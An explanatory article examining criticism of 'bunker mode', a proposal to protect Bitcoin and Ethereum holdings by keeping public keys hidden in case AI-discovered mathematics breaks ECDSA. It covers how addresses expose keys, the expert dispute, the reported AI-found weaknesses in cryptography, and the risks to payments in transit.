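# Criticism of "bunker mode" as protection for crypto holders against AI attacks

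## What is bunker mode and what does it hide?

Bunker mode is a precaution for cryptocurrency holders that Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, proposed on 7 October 2026. The foundation is a non-profit that supports the development of Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency network after Bitcoin. Drake feared that artificial intelligence (AI) might find a mathematical way to break the digital signatures that protect coins on both networks. He advised holders to gradually move their funds to addresses that have never signed a payment, because an attacker would need information that becomes public only when an address signs one.

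Some cryptographers saw no evidence for the threat that bunker mode is meant to address. Other critics argued that hidden keys protect coins only until the owner spends them, that the routine is costly, and that it does nothing against a thief who tricks an owner into giving up access. To judge these objections, a reader needs to know how coin ownership works.

### From private key to address

Bitcoin and Ethereum each run on thousands of computers that keep copies of a public ledger, the blockchain. The ledger assigns amounts of coin to addresses, and no bank or registry holds the owners' names. Owning a coin means being able to produce a digital signature that these computers accept as permission to move it. A wallet (an app or a small device) stores the secrets needed to sign.

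The first of these secrets is the private key, a number that the wallet picks at random from about 2^256 possibilities, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. Whoever knows the number can spend the coins, and the owner usually can't get them back. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) points out that a single forged signature is enough for an irreversible theft. The paper comes from Google's quantum computing group, and Drake is a co-author.

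From the private key the wallet computes the public key. Both networks use the same elliptic curve, secp256k1, which is the set of points that satisfy the equation y² = x³ + 7, where all the arithmetic works with remainders after division by a very large prime number. A simple rule allows anyone to "add" two points on the curve and get a third. The published standard for the curve includes a starting point, G. If the private key is d, then the public key is the point Q that results from adding G to itself d times:

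Q = d × G

A computer can use doubling to avoid carrying out all d additions. To reach 100 × G, for example, it doubles six times, starting from G, to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on up to 64G, and then adds 64G, 32G and 4G. Even a full-size private key requires only a few hundred such operations, which a phone finishes in a fraction of a second.

No one has published a comparable shortcut for the other direction. Working out d from G and Q is the *elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem*, and the best published methods for ordinary computers need about 2^128 steps on a curve of this size. That number has 39 digits, and all the world's computers together could not come close to performing that many steps. But nobody has proved that a shortcut does not exist, so the security of the coins rests on several decades of failed attempts to find one. With such a shortcut, an attacker could work out the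 private key from a public key and sign payments exactly as the owner does.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could in principle do this, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in the 1990s, but no such machine exists yet. People in the field call the day when one does "Q-day". Drake warned that AI might discover a new method for ordinary computers before then.

In the last step, the wallet turns the public key into an address using a hash function, which converts any input into a short fingerprint. For a classic Bitcoin address, it applies two hash functions in a row, which produces 160 bits. An Ethereum address is the last 20 bytes (also 160 bits) of a hash of the public key, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an evaluation of the quantum threat to both currencies. The fingerprint is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

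A payer needs only the address, which is a hash of the owner's public key, so coins can sit on the ledger for years without the key itself appearing there. Every method for solving the discrete logarithm problem takes the public key as input, and an attacker who had only the hash could not use even a perfect method. The attacker would have to try key pairs until one matched the address, which would take around 2^160 attempts.

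*Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) treats the hash and the signature as two separate locks, which people often confuse. Someone who reversed only the hash would learn a public key, which isn't enough to spend the coins. To steal coins while they sit at a fresh address, an attacker has to reverse the hash and then break the elliptic-curve signature.

### What the first signature reveals

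The hash stops hiding the public key once the owner spends. To move coins, the wallet signs the payment details with the private key, and the other computers need the public key to check the signature.

When someone spends bitcoin from a classic address, the payment includes their full public key and a signature. Each computer on the network hashes the key, compares the result with the hash on the ledger, and then checks the signature. Anyone can read the key from then on.

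Ethereum payments do not contain the public key as a separate item, but this makes no difference, because the signature gives it away. The scheme that Ethereum accounts and older Bitcoin addresses use is ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The wallet first hashes the payment details into a number z. It then picks a second secret number k, which it uses once, and computes the point R = k × G. The signature consists of two numbers: r, which is the horizontal coordinate of R, and

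s = (z + r × d) / k

(again with a form of remainder arithmetic). An outsider who sees r, s and z has one equation with two unknowns, k and d, so the private key stays secret. The same equation, however, rearranges into

Q = (s × R − z × G) / r

and here an outsider knows everything on the right-hand side. The point R follows from r and one extra bit of information that the payment carries. Ethereum's computers make this calculation for every ordinary payment in order to find out who sent it. As *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) puts it, every account that has sent a transaction has therefore exposed its public key.

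The following table sums up what an outsider can see at an ordinary hashed address.

| | Before the first signature | After the first signature |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and incoming payments | Visible | Visible |
| Address (hash of the public key) | Visible | Visible |
| Public key | Hidden | Visible for good |
| Private key | Hidden | Hidden, unless someone breaks ECDSA |

Bunker mode is a plan to keep as much money as possible in the middle column of the table. It hides only the public key, which is the one row that changes, and not how much an address holds or where the coins came from. An owner cannot hide a key again once it has been exposed, because the ledger keeps every past payment. The only remedy is to empty the old address and keep it empty.

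How hard that is depends on the network. Bitcoin's ledger records separate coins, each of which must be spent whole. If 10 bitcoin arrived at an unused address in one payment and the owner wants to pay someone 1, the transaction spends all 10, sends 1 to the payee, and returns 9 (less a fee) as change. The wallet can send the change to a new address in the same transaction, so the key just revealed no longer controls any funds. An Ethereum account instead holds a balance, like a bank account. If the owner sends 1 ether from an account holding 10, the other 9 stay there under a key that is now exposed. The owner of an ordinary account cannot replace that key, and must open a new account and move the 9 there in a second transaction.

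The counts reflect this difference, although they come from different analysts and are not strictly comparable. Stone cites Rafael Schultze-Kraft, a co-founder of the data firm Glassnode, who found about 6.26 million bitcoin, roughly 31% of the supply, at addresses with exposed keys. For Ethereum, *Quantum Horizon* estimates the exposed share at 50 to 65% of all ether, or about 61 to 79 million, and gives 55 to 60% as the most defensible range.

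Bitcoin can be exposed even if no signature has revealed its public key. Some of the oldest entries on the ledger contain the public key itself rather than a hash of it, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that these hold over 1.7 million bitcoin. The newer Taproot addresses also show a public key from the start. Their signature scheme, Schnorr, is different but uses the same curve, so a method for deriving private keys from public keys would work against them too. A new Taproot address is therefore useless for bunker mode, even if it has never been used to sign anything.

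### What Drake proposed

Drake published the proposal as a post on X. *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'* (Torpey, 2026) quotes its central claim that it was now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA would break before Q-day, "in the worst case in months not years". Drake based this on a run of AI results in mathematics and a suspicion that the US government was holding back results in cryptography.

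The post also defined a break as fast recovery of a private key on available hardware. Drake's examples were one week for "fast" and a large cluster of GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, for "available hardware". A discovery that cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^110 would be major news among cryptographers, but it would not be a break under this definition, because nobody could carry out 2^110 steps in a week.

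An attack that takes a week can only succeed against a key that has been exposed for about that long. Babbush and colleagues call this an at-rest attack, because it targets money that stays under an exposed key. They contrast it with an attack fast enough to catch a payment before it is recorded in the ledger, which takes about 12 seconds on Ethereum and 10 minutes on average on Bitcoin. Hiding the public key is an obvious defence against the slow kind. Babbush and colleagues had already recommended it in case the first quantum computers turn out to be slow. The first step would be to stop reusing public keys and to expose as few as possible, and a full change of signature scheme could come later. In October Drake applied this advice to AI.

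Drake said the industry should "calmly begin planning" and then start a controlled mass migration to fresh addresses, with large holders going first. Torpey gives the exchange Binance, the broker Robinhood and the stablecoin company Tether as Drake's examples, and Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, adds the exchanges Bitbank and Bitfinex. This order makes sense if breaking each key takes an attacker a week on an expensive cluster, since the attacker would then pick the richest exposed addresses. Drake thanked Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, whose large and well-known holdings have exposed keys and might draw the first attacks away from smaller holders.

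After the move, a holder can still spend, but each address is good for only one signature, so whatever is left must go to another fresh address. Wise says this full sweep of the funds should happen at once, ideally in the same block (the batch of payments the network adds to the ledger together). A Bitcoin wallet can do this with its change, as in the example above, but on Ethereum it is an extra step after each payment. Wise compares the result to deep cold storage, which means keeping long-term savings offline and rarely touching them.

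Drake also told holders not to rush, on the grounds that a rushed migration would do more harm than good. The plan itself provided no way to leave bunker mode. "Exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography," Drake wrote, meaning signatures that would survive whatever AI had found. Holders would have to wait for others to deliver these signatures. Bitcoin's rules do not yet include them, and Drake promised to push for faster work on them at Ethereum.

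Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave the idea qualified support the same day. He said people should take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and reduce their exposure to cryptography that might be vulnerable to it. He did not recommend rushing to move funds, and said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks.

Some of the coverage was less careful than the post. Wise reported a prediction that AI "will" break elliptic curve cryptography within months, and wrote that Drake regarded the breakthrough as essentially inevitable. Drake's sentence describes only a possibility, gives months as the worst case, and assigns no probability. Torpey's headline keeps the word "could" but also drops the worst case. Wise's headline also changes "begin planning" to "initiate", a smaller change because Drake did want the migration to start. The distinction affects what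 the critics have to show. If ECDSA were still unbroken a year later, that would refute a prediction of a break within months but not a worst case, which critics would have to challenge by showing that there was no good reason to take it seriously.

Drake later changed the plan. According to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the crypto news site Unchained, Drake said on 3 December that individuals with less than $10 million need not act. Drake said custodians, which hold coins for others, should migrate over 8 to 12 weeks and change address with each spend. Drake also urged Binance to move the funds at two exposed Bitcoin addresses "ASAP". If the summary is accurate, the migration no longer included ordinary holders, as it had in October, and had become more urgent for at least one very large holder.

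### Old advice under a new name

Bitcoin users were the quickest to object, because they already knew the plan. Avoiding address reuse is among the oldest advice in Bitcoin. In October 2008, before the network started, Satoshi recommended using a new key pair for each transaction. Wise says Drake's post essentially describes this well-known practice as though it were new. Juan Galt, a pseudonymous reporter for Bitcoin Magazine, was ruder: "Only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'." The name wasn't new either. Adam Back, a cryptographer who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, pointed to a 2019 post in which he had used it, though he was discussing an unrelated problem, how Bitcoin will pay for its security in the long run.

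The critics are right that the technique is not new. A Bitcoin wallet that uses a hashed address once and sends the change to a new one already follows Drake's rule for spending, so its owner has nothing to learn from the post. Satoshi's stated reason for the practice in 2008 was privacy rather than security, to stop outsiders from linking several payments to one owner. But Bitcoin developers have for years given protection against a possible attack on public keys as a second reason, so the security argument also predates Drake.

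The advice still has some value as a reminder, whatever one thinks of the reason for it. Many holders evidently reuse addresses, though every Bitcoin user is supposed to know not to. Of the 6.26 million exposed bitcoin in Schultze-Kraft's count, about 4.33 million are exposed because their owners received money at an address they had already spent from. The exposed share of the supply has also risen, from 24.8% in early 2021 to about 31%.

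Galt's joke also contains a serious point in Drake's favour. Most people on Ethereum keep one account for years, so more than half of all ether sits under exposed keys. What is ordinary good practice in Bitcoin would be a real change of habit there. The old advice is also mostly about the next payment, whereas Drake was asking exchanges and other large holders to move money that had long been sitting at exposed addresses. That is a far bigger request. Whether it was sensible depends on how likely the break is and what the move would cost, and the criticism that bunker mode is nothing new addresses neither question.

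## Is there evidence that AI can break the signatures?

When Drake proposed bunker mode in October 2026, nobody had publicly shown that AI could weaken ECDSA. Drake's reasons for concern were indirect: AI had become very good at mathematics, elliptic curves have more mathematical structure to exploit than hash functions do, and AI companies had published suspiciously little about cryptography. Critics replied within a day or so that none of this was evidence of a break. Two months later, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that they made the discoveries, but neither they nor any government has named the affected cryptography.

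### The October dispute

On 6 October, the day before Drake's post, OpenAI published 377 new mathematical results from an internal model. Drake reasoned that if AI could produce results at that rate, it might also find a shortcut for the discrete logarithm problem.

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase and a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, called the warning fear-mongering. Torpey reports that Lindell saw "no evidence whatsoever" of a coming break in elliptic curve cryptography. Lindell argued that an AI model's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that the problems cryptographers assume to be hard are easy. Some of them may really be hard, and if there is no fast way to derive a private key from a public key, no AI can find one, however good it is at mathematics.

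This is correct, but the AI results are still relevant. Confidence in the curve rests on decades of failed attempts to break it rather than on a proof. Those failures are mostly evidence that a shortcut is hard for people to find, and weaker evidence that one would be hard to find for an AI that works much faster and has different strengths. The results of 6 October were therefore a reason to be somewhat less sure of the curve, though they didn't show how much less.

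Rob Hamilton, chief executive of the bitcoin custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch, accepted that the mathematics might fail one day but asked which part of it was actually weakening. Hamilton, who is not a cryptographer, also asked which open problems would break ECDSA if solved, other than the discrete logarithm problem itself and P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). If there are no others, hundreds of results elsewhere in mathematics don't bring a break any closer. He thought the recent breakthroughs had answered particular questions without making hard problems easier in general.

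Adam Back replied with one word, "fud-burger", from the abbreviation for fear, uncertainty and doubt, and gave no argument that could be tested. Both sides had interests in the matter. Lindell works for an exchange that would have to carry out a migration, and Back runs a Bitcoin company. Drake works on a rival network and has often criticised Bitcoin's long-term security, but rivalry explains little here, because a break of ECDSA would harm Ethereum at least as much.

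Drake's second reason was that elliptic curves have a rich structure. For example, anyone can add the starting point G to a public key Q to get the public key for the next private key, d + 1. This is harmless by itself, but the whole system consists of regular relations like this one, and an attacker may be able to use them. Shor's quantum method exploits such a regularity. Designers of hash functions try to leave none, so that changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output in no usable pattern. Quantum computers therefore offer a much smaller advantage against hashes.

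Lindell rejected the comparison as conjecture and replied that hash functions have been broken more often than elliptic curves. The historical record supports this. Two of the most widely used hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, had to be retired after researchers learned to construct *collisions*, which are pairs of inputs with the same fingerprint. Elliptic curves have failed only in special cases. In the 1990s mathematicians found fast attacks on a few families of curves, and designers of standards have avoided those families since.

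A coin thief, however, needs more than a collision, in which the attacker chooses both inputs. To take the coins at a fresh address, the thief has to find a public key that matches a fingerprint the owner has already fixed. That is far harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it even for MD5. Lindell's history is therefore weak evidence about the property that bunker mode relies on. The signature is also a separate protection, so even weak hashes would only make bunker mode less useful than Drake thought.

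The third reason was that OpenAI's release contained little on cryptography, as did similar releases from others. Drake took this as a sign that somebody was holding results back. Drake claimed to have seen the US government censor academic work on quantum attacks and wrote, "Backroom interventionism is my base case." This was the weakest evidence of the three, because the releases would contain equally little if the models had discovered nothing. Drake favored the suppression explanation because of personal experience, which readers could not check and which concerned quantum computing rather than AI.

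Lindell was dismissive, but Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson were more worried. Some time before the December announcements, Aaronson wrote that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and he predicted that some of the new algorithms would break cryptography in use. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), many of the rumours that followed seem to have come from people who mistook this forecast for inside knowledge.

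### What officials and the AI companies have confirmed

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The version that the NSA published adds that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies named no company or algorithm.

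*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported, however, that on the same day as this reassurance, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a notice urging organisations to act on its existing timetable, citing the American advisory as a further reason to do so. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, briefed journalists the next day. He told them that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned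 of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He called it "the domain of national security" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

The companies identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie "in the underlying mathematics", so these are not programming mistakes that a software update could correct. The findings are unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published five days earlier, and they leave the US post-quantum standards intact. The companies agreed that there was no immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods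 and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

These statements show that two competing companies each found weaknesses, that two governments treat them as real, and that both companies are bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The companies also explained that the post-quantum standards don't share the problem because they rest on different mathematical principles. Those standards are meant to replace the older public-key systems, chiefly RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and systems built on discrete logarithms, including elliptic curves. The weaknesses therefore probably lie somewhere in this older group, but no official source has narrowed it down further.

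The US standards agency NIST announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old ones. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of confidence refers to the research Anthropic had reported, which seems to mean the lattice papers, and that NIST did not mention the private disclosures. Soghoian also understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

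Crypto holders reacted before they had details. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, and on 3 December Drake called on custodians to migrate within weeks. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a CoinDesk report that 50 bitcoin were moved that day from each of four wallets, untouched since Bitcoin's first year, to newer types of address. The timing suggests the owners were reacting to the warning. But none of this is further evidence of a break, because traders and wallet owners were responding to the same few sentences as everyone else.

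### Why many experts suspect elliptic curves

The case that the discoveries concern elliptic curves comes from unofficial sources. A few have some direct knowledge or heard from someone who does, and others inferred it from public documents.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, belongs to the first group. He wrote on X that the company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". Asked what to replace, he told people to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. His advice doesn't establish that both are weak, because someone who had promised not to reveal which system was weak might well name both.

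In an addition to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, an elliptic curve that much of the internet uses, was broken. Schneier did not know the details and warned readers that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack it in practice.

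The browser maker Mozilla similarly understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, and that the attack is classical, meaning it runs on ordinary computers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) adds that nobody has shared the discovery itself with Mozilla. It also reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Google's announcement does not mention the discoveries, but it singles out P-256, the curve that Schneier's source named.

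Earlier, on 30 November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the report, in which Chen's list of sensitive topics includes discrete logarithms, factoring and lattice problems. The list covers nearly all of public-key cryptography, so it reflects what OpenAI feared its AI might find and doesn't indicate any actual results.

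Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, made the most influential inference. Within hours of the NSA's announcement, he concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He had no inside information and worked from the technical guidance that the NSA published with its warning.

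Under that guidance, operators should inventory their cryptography and look in particular for certain algorithms. The examples include every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, two larger curves whose names give their size in bits, so P-256 is covered but not named. They also include EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually relies on a different 256-bit curve, and a family of techniques that mostly use groups of about the same size. RSA is not among the examples. Where an organisation cannot yet switch to post-quantum signatures, the NSA recommends P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as the base for new infrastructure, and it tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems.

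Valsorda also concluded that the attack is probably classical, because a new quantum method would be no great threat without better quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no progress on those. He thought the agency was in a hurry because it now accepted a widely available combination of old and new methods for encrypted connections, which it had previously advised against.

Other specialists found the reading persuasive. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that some elliptic curves no longer seemed to count as strong enough. He took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. This is hard to reconcile with Prince's advice to suspect RSA as well, and the public documents don't resolve the difference.

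Part of the list has an innocent explanation. The security developer Matthew Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm's absence from the approved list does not mean that the agency thinks it insecure. P-256 was already missing from the older of the two lists that the guidance cites, which requires P-384 or stronger, so its exclusion is no sign of a recent discovery. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, also stresses that the NSA has neither described any algorithm as broken nor confirmed Valsorda's interpretation. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

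Garrett's explanation fits the treatment of RSA less well. By the usual estimates, 2,048-bit RSA is somewhat easier to break than a 256-bit curve. If the agency were only repeating its old preference for larger keys, it would have had at least as much reason to warn about the smaller RSA keys, but it made an allowance for them and listed the curves as something to hunt for. The allowance could still have been for convenience, since old equipment often supports nothing else. But together with Schneier's source and Chrome's decision, the difference in treatment makes a weakness in 256-bit curves the most likely explanation of the public evidence.

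Bitcoin and Ethereum use secp256k1, a curve that is the same size as P-256 but has a different equation. Neither the officials nor Valsorda mentioned it. A weakness in 256-bit curves generally would affect secp256k1, but a weakness specific to P-256 might not. The NSA's examples cover more than one kind of curve, which makes a weakness specific to P-256 somewhat less likely.

### What the December news did to the objections

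Lindell described the public record accurately on 8 October, but his statement would now need a qualification. Two companies have found weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used cryptography, the kind of event for which he saw no evidence. Whether those weaknesses affect the assumption he was defending, the hardness of elliptic curves, can only be inferred from hints. A proof in one field still does not make a problem in another field easy, but that argument has lost most of its practical force because models from the same companies have found weaknesses in cryptography.

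Drake's argument from silence looks stronger than it did. At least two companies have made important discoveries about cryptography and withheld them after consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when", as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) also reports. But the companies described cooperation, and nothing they said suggests that officials silenced them against their will. We also don't know whether the discoveries existed when Drake wrote, because the companies place them "in recent months" and refuse to be more exact. The thin results of 6 October may therefore have had an ordinary cause.

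No one has publicly answered Hamilton's question about which part of the mathematics is weakening. There is now good reason, as there wasn't in October, to think that an answer exists, but outsiders can't examine it or judge its scope. The support for Lindell's remark about the history of hash functions is also unchanged. The NSA's list covers signatures, certificates and key exchange, so the absence of hash functions from it isn't evidence of their strength or weakness.

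The critics' strongest remaining argument concerns the severity of the threat. No public source reports a break in Drake's sense, with a private key recovered in about a week on available hardware. On 3 December experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' confirmation two days later did not prove the experts wrong in this everyday sense of "cracked". Schneier thinks the advance almost certainly does not expose working systems. Valsorda, who is less comfortable, suggests that "immediate and widespread" might describe a barely practical attack that only a few rich organisations could afford, and warns that such attacks tend to improve.

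The NSA's haste is a poor guide to how soon coins would be at risk. Bellovin points out that the agency protects secrets for 75 years or more and worries about adversaries who record encrypted messages today to read them decades later. A copied message stays vulnerable whatever its owner does, but the owner of coins can move them at any time before an attack becomes practical, which makes the old key worthless to a thief.

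The official reassurances don't fully apply to crypto holders either. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, but banks can reverse fraudulent payments, which is normally impossible on a blockchain. He also expected the discovery to remain a matter for states rather than criminals. That is less reassuring for a large crypto exchange than for most people, because North Korea's government hackers are among the biggest thieves of cryptocurrency.

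## What happens when coins in a hidden-key address are spent?

Spending coins requires a signature, which reveals the public key that bunker mode keeps hidden. Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, therefore objected that coins in bunker mode are safe only until they are moved. Taken literally, this would mean that holders could not safely spend their coins, or even leave bunker mode by moving them to a better signature scheme, because that move also requires a signature under the old one.

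The objection covers two risks. A thief might take money left at the old address after the payment, or capture the payment itself before the network confirms it. How serious each risk is depends on how long the thief needs to derive the private key from the public key.

### From signature to confirmation

Suppose an owner has 10 bitcoin at a fresh address and pays 1 to a shop. The owner's wallet signs the payment and includes the public key in it. The wallet then sends the payment to a computer on the Bitcoin network, often one that the wallet's maker runs, and its operator is the first outsider who can read the key. That computer checks the signature and forwards the payment to other computers on the network. Within seconds, thousands of machines hold it in their *mempool*, the queue of payments not yet on the ledger. Anyone can run such a machine, so anyone can now read the key.

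The payment waits in the queue until a miner (a company or person that competes to add blocks to the ledger) includes it in a block. The coins have then left the old address, but careful recipients wait for a few more blocks because the network occasionally replaces its newest block with a competing one.

When an Ethereum owner pays from an account that has never signed anything, most wallets send the signed payment to a company that runs Ethereum computers on their behalf. That company can immediately calculate the public key from the signature, and so can everyone else once the payment reaches the public queue. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds, and Babbush and colleagues note that most payments go through in less than a minute.

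Owners can keep the key private for part of this time by sending the transaction directly to whoever assembles the block. Some Bitcoin miners accept such transactions for a fee, and Ethereum has private channels to the firms that assemble its blocks. The key then becomes public only when the block does. Babbush and colleagues regard this as a partial defence. The owner has to trust the firm that receives the transaction, and if the network discards the block, the key is public while the transaction is unconfirmed again.

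### Money left at the old address

A Bitcoin owner can leave money behind without noticing. Suppose the address had received its 10 bitcoin in three payments, of 2, 3 and 5. To pay the shop 1 bitcoin, the wallet may spend only the 2-bitcoin payment and send the change to a new address. The other 8 bitcoin stay at the old address, and their key is now visible. To follow Drake's rule, the wallet has to spend everything at the address at once. The owner must also watch for later payments, since a customer or employer who saved the old address may keep using it.

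An Ethereum payment leaves a remainder in the account unless the owner empties it, and Drake's same-block sweep is meant to deal with that remainder. The owner can sign the payment and the sweep in advance and send them together, but there is no guarantee that one block will include both. Since 2025, Ethereum has allowed an ordinary account to act temporarily as a program (EIP-7702), so a suitable wallet can make the payment and the sweep in a single transaction. The owner also has to move any other tokens in the account, which adds fees and work.

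Babbush and colleagues, who include Drake, wrote earlier in 2026 that Ethereum users could do nothing themselves about this exposure. In bunker mode, the owner avoids it by abandoning the account. The money is safe, but the owner loses an address that other people recognise and may have to close loans or give up a voting record attached to it.

The urgency of the sweep depends on how quickly a key can be broken. At Drake's one week per key, a GPU cluster could recover about 52 private keys a year, so the 1,000 richest Ethereum accounts alone would take it 19 years. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer could work through the same number in less than nine days. Under a one-week break, someone who forgets a few hundred dollars at an old address is unlikely to lose them soon, but an exchange that leaves a large reserve there faces a real risk.

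### The payment in transit

A thief who recovers the private key before a payment is confirmed can sign a rival payment of the same coins. Both signatures are valid, so the outcome depends on which payment gets into a block. If recovering the key takes a week, the thief has almost no chance. Bitcoin adds about 1,008 blocks in a week, and Ethereum has 50,400 slots. A payment with an adequate fee should be in one of the first few, leaving the address empty long before the thief has the key.

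The calculation for Bitcoin is simple, because blocks arrive at random with an average gap of 10 minutes. If recovering a key takes T minutes, the chance that no block arrives in that time is

P = e^(−T/10)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to several speeds and assumes that the payment goes into the next available block.

| Time to recover the key | Average number of Bitcoin blocks in that time | Chance that no Bitcoin block has arrived | Ethereum slots in that time |
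|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 0.9 | 41% | 45 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 5% | 150 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 0.25% | 300 |
| 1 day | 144 | Practically zero | 7,200 |
| 1 week | 1,008 | Practically zero | 50,400 |

By this measure, Drake's same-block rule is stricter than his own figure requires. An Ethereum user who moves the remaining coins a day after the payment still has six days to spare. The rule makes more sense as a precaution in case a key can be broken faster than expected.

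The assumption about the next block can fail when the network is busy. Babbush and colleagues point out that Bitcoin payments can then wait for days. A rush of frightened holders would cause this kind of congestion. Bitcoin's standard software keeps an unconfirmed payment in the queue for up to two weeks by default, which is longer than Drake's week. A thief can start working on the key as soon as it becomes visible, so an owner whose payment is stuck should replace it with one that offers a higher fee. If the network drops the payment, the coins haven't moved but the key is still public, so the address no longer counts as fresh.

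Large holders often have some extra protection because their addresses require several signatures. A payment from an address that needs any three of five keys typically reveals all five public keys, and a thief has to recover three of the corresponding private keys. This would take a single cluster three weeks, but three clusters could do it in one week because the work on each key is independent.

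Qureshi's objection is weak against the break that Drake described. The coins are exposed only for the minutes or hours that a payment takes, and an attack that needs a week can't finish in that time. That leaves only the inconvenience of repeating the whole procedure for every payment.

### If the break takes minutes

Qureshi is right about a much faster break. The best-known published estimate of one is in the Google paper that Drake co-authored, and it concerns quantum computers rather than AI. Babbush and colleagues calculated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could derive a private key on Bitcoin's curve in 18 to 23 minutes. About half of that work is the same for every address, so the machine could do it beforehand. It would then need about 9 to 12 minutes after the public key appeared.

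If recovering the key takes 9 minutes, Babbush and colleagues put the risk to a Bitcoin payment at slightly less than 41%, as in the first row of the table. Two of their assumptions raise the estimate: the thief sees the key almost immediately, and the rival payment always wins if the original is still waiting when the key is recovered. Assuming an uncongested network lowers it. The risk is much lower for currencies with shorter gaps between blocks. It is below 3% for Litecoin, which has a target of one block every 2.5 minutes, and below one in 8,000 for Dogecoin, which has a target of one a minute. They think early machines of this kind probably couldn't intercept Ethereum payments at all.

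The 9-minute estimate doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on the design of a quantum computer that nobody has built. A new mathematical method running on GPUs could take any amount of time. Bitcoin's waiting times, however, are the same for either kind of attack. Babbush and colleagues conclude that if breaking a key takes longer than 30 to 60 minutes, a high enough fee can probably protect any payment. If it takes less time, the owner and the thief may end up bidding against each other for a place in the next block. The thief can offer nearly all of the stolen money as a fee, so an owner who wins may have little left.

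Bitcoin's average gap of 10 minutes between blocks could also lengthen in a crisis. If the price fell sharply, some miners would switch off their machines, and the network corrects for this only once every 2,016 blocks, normally about two weeks. If half the mining power left, the average gap would double to 20 minutes, and the chance that an attacker who needs nine minutes to break a key would finish before the first block would rise from 41% to 64%. If breaking the key took a week, about 500 blocks would still be mined in that time.

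A figure like Drake's week might fit the slower quantum computers described in the same paper. Computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms carry out each operation 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than the machine in the 9-minute estimate. Multiplying 9 minutes by these factors gives roughly 15 hours to six days. The paper's recommendation to hide public keys was for this slow case. In his October plan, Drake implicitly assumed that an AI-discovered method would also be slow, but he gave no reason for this.

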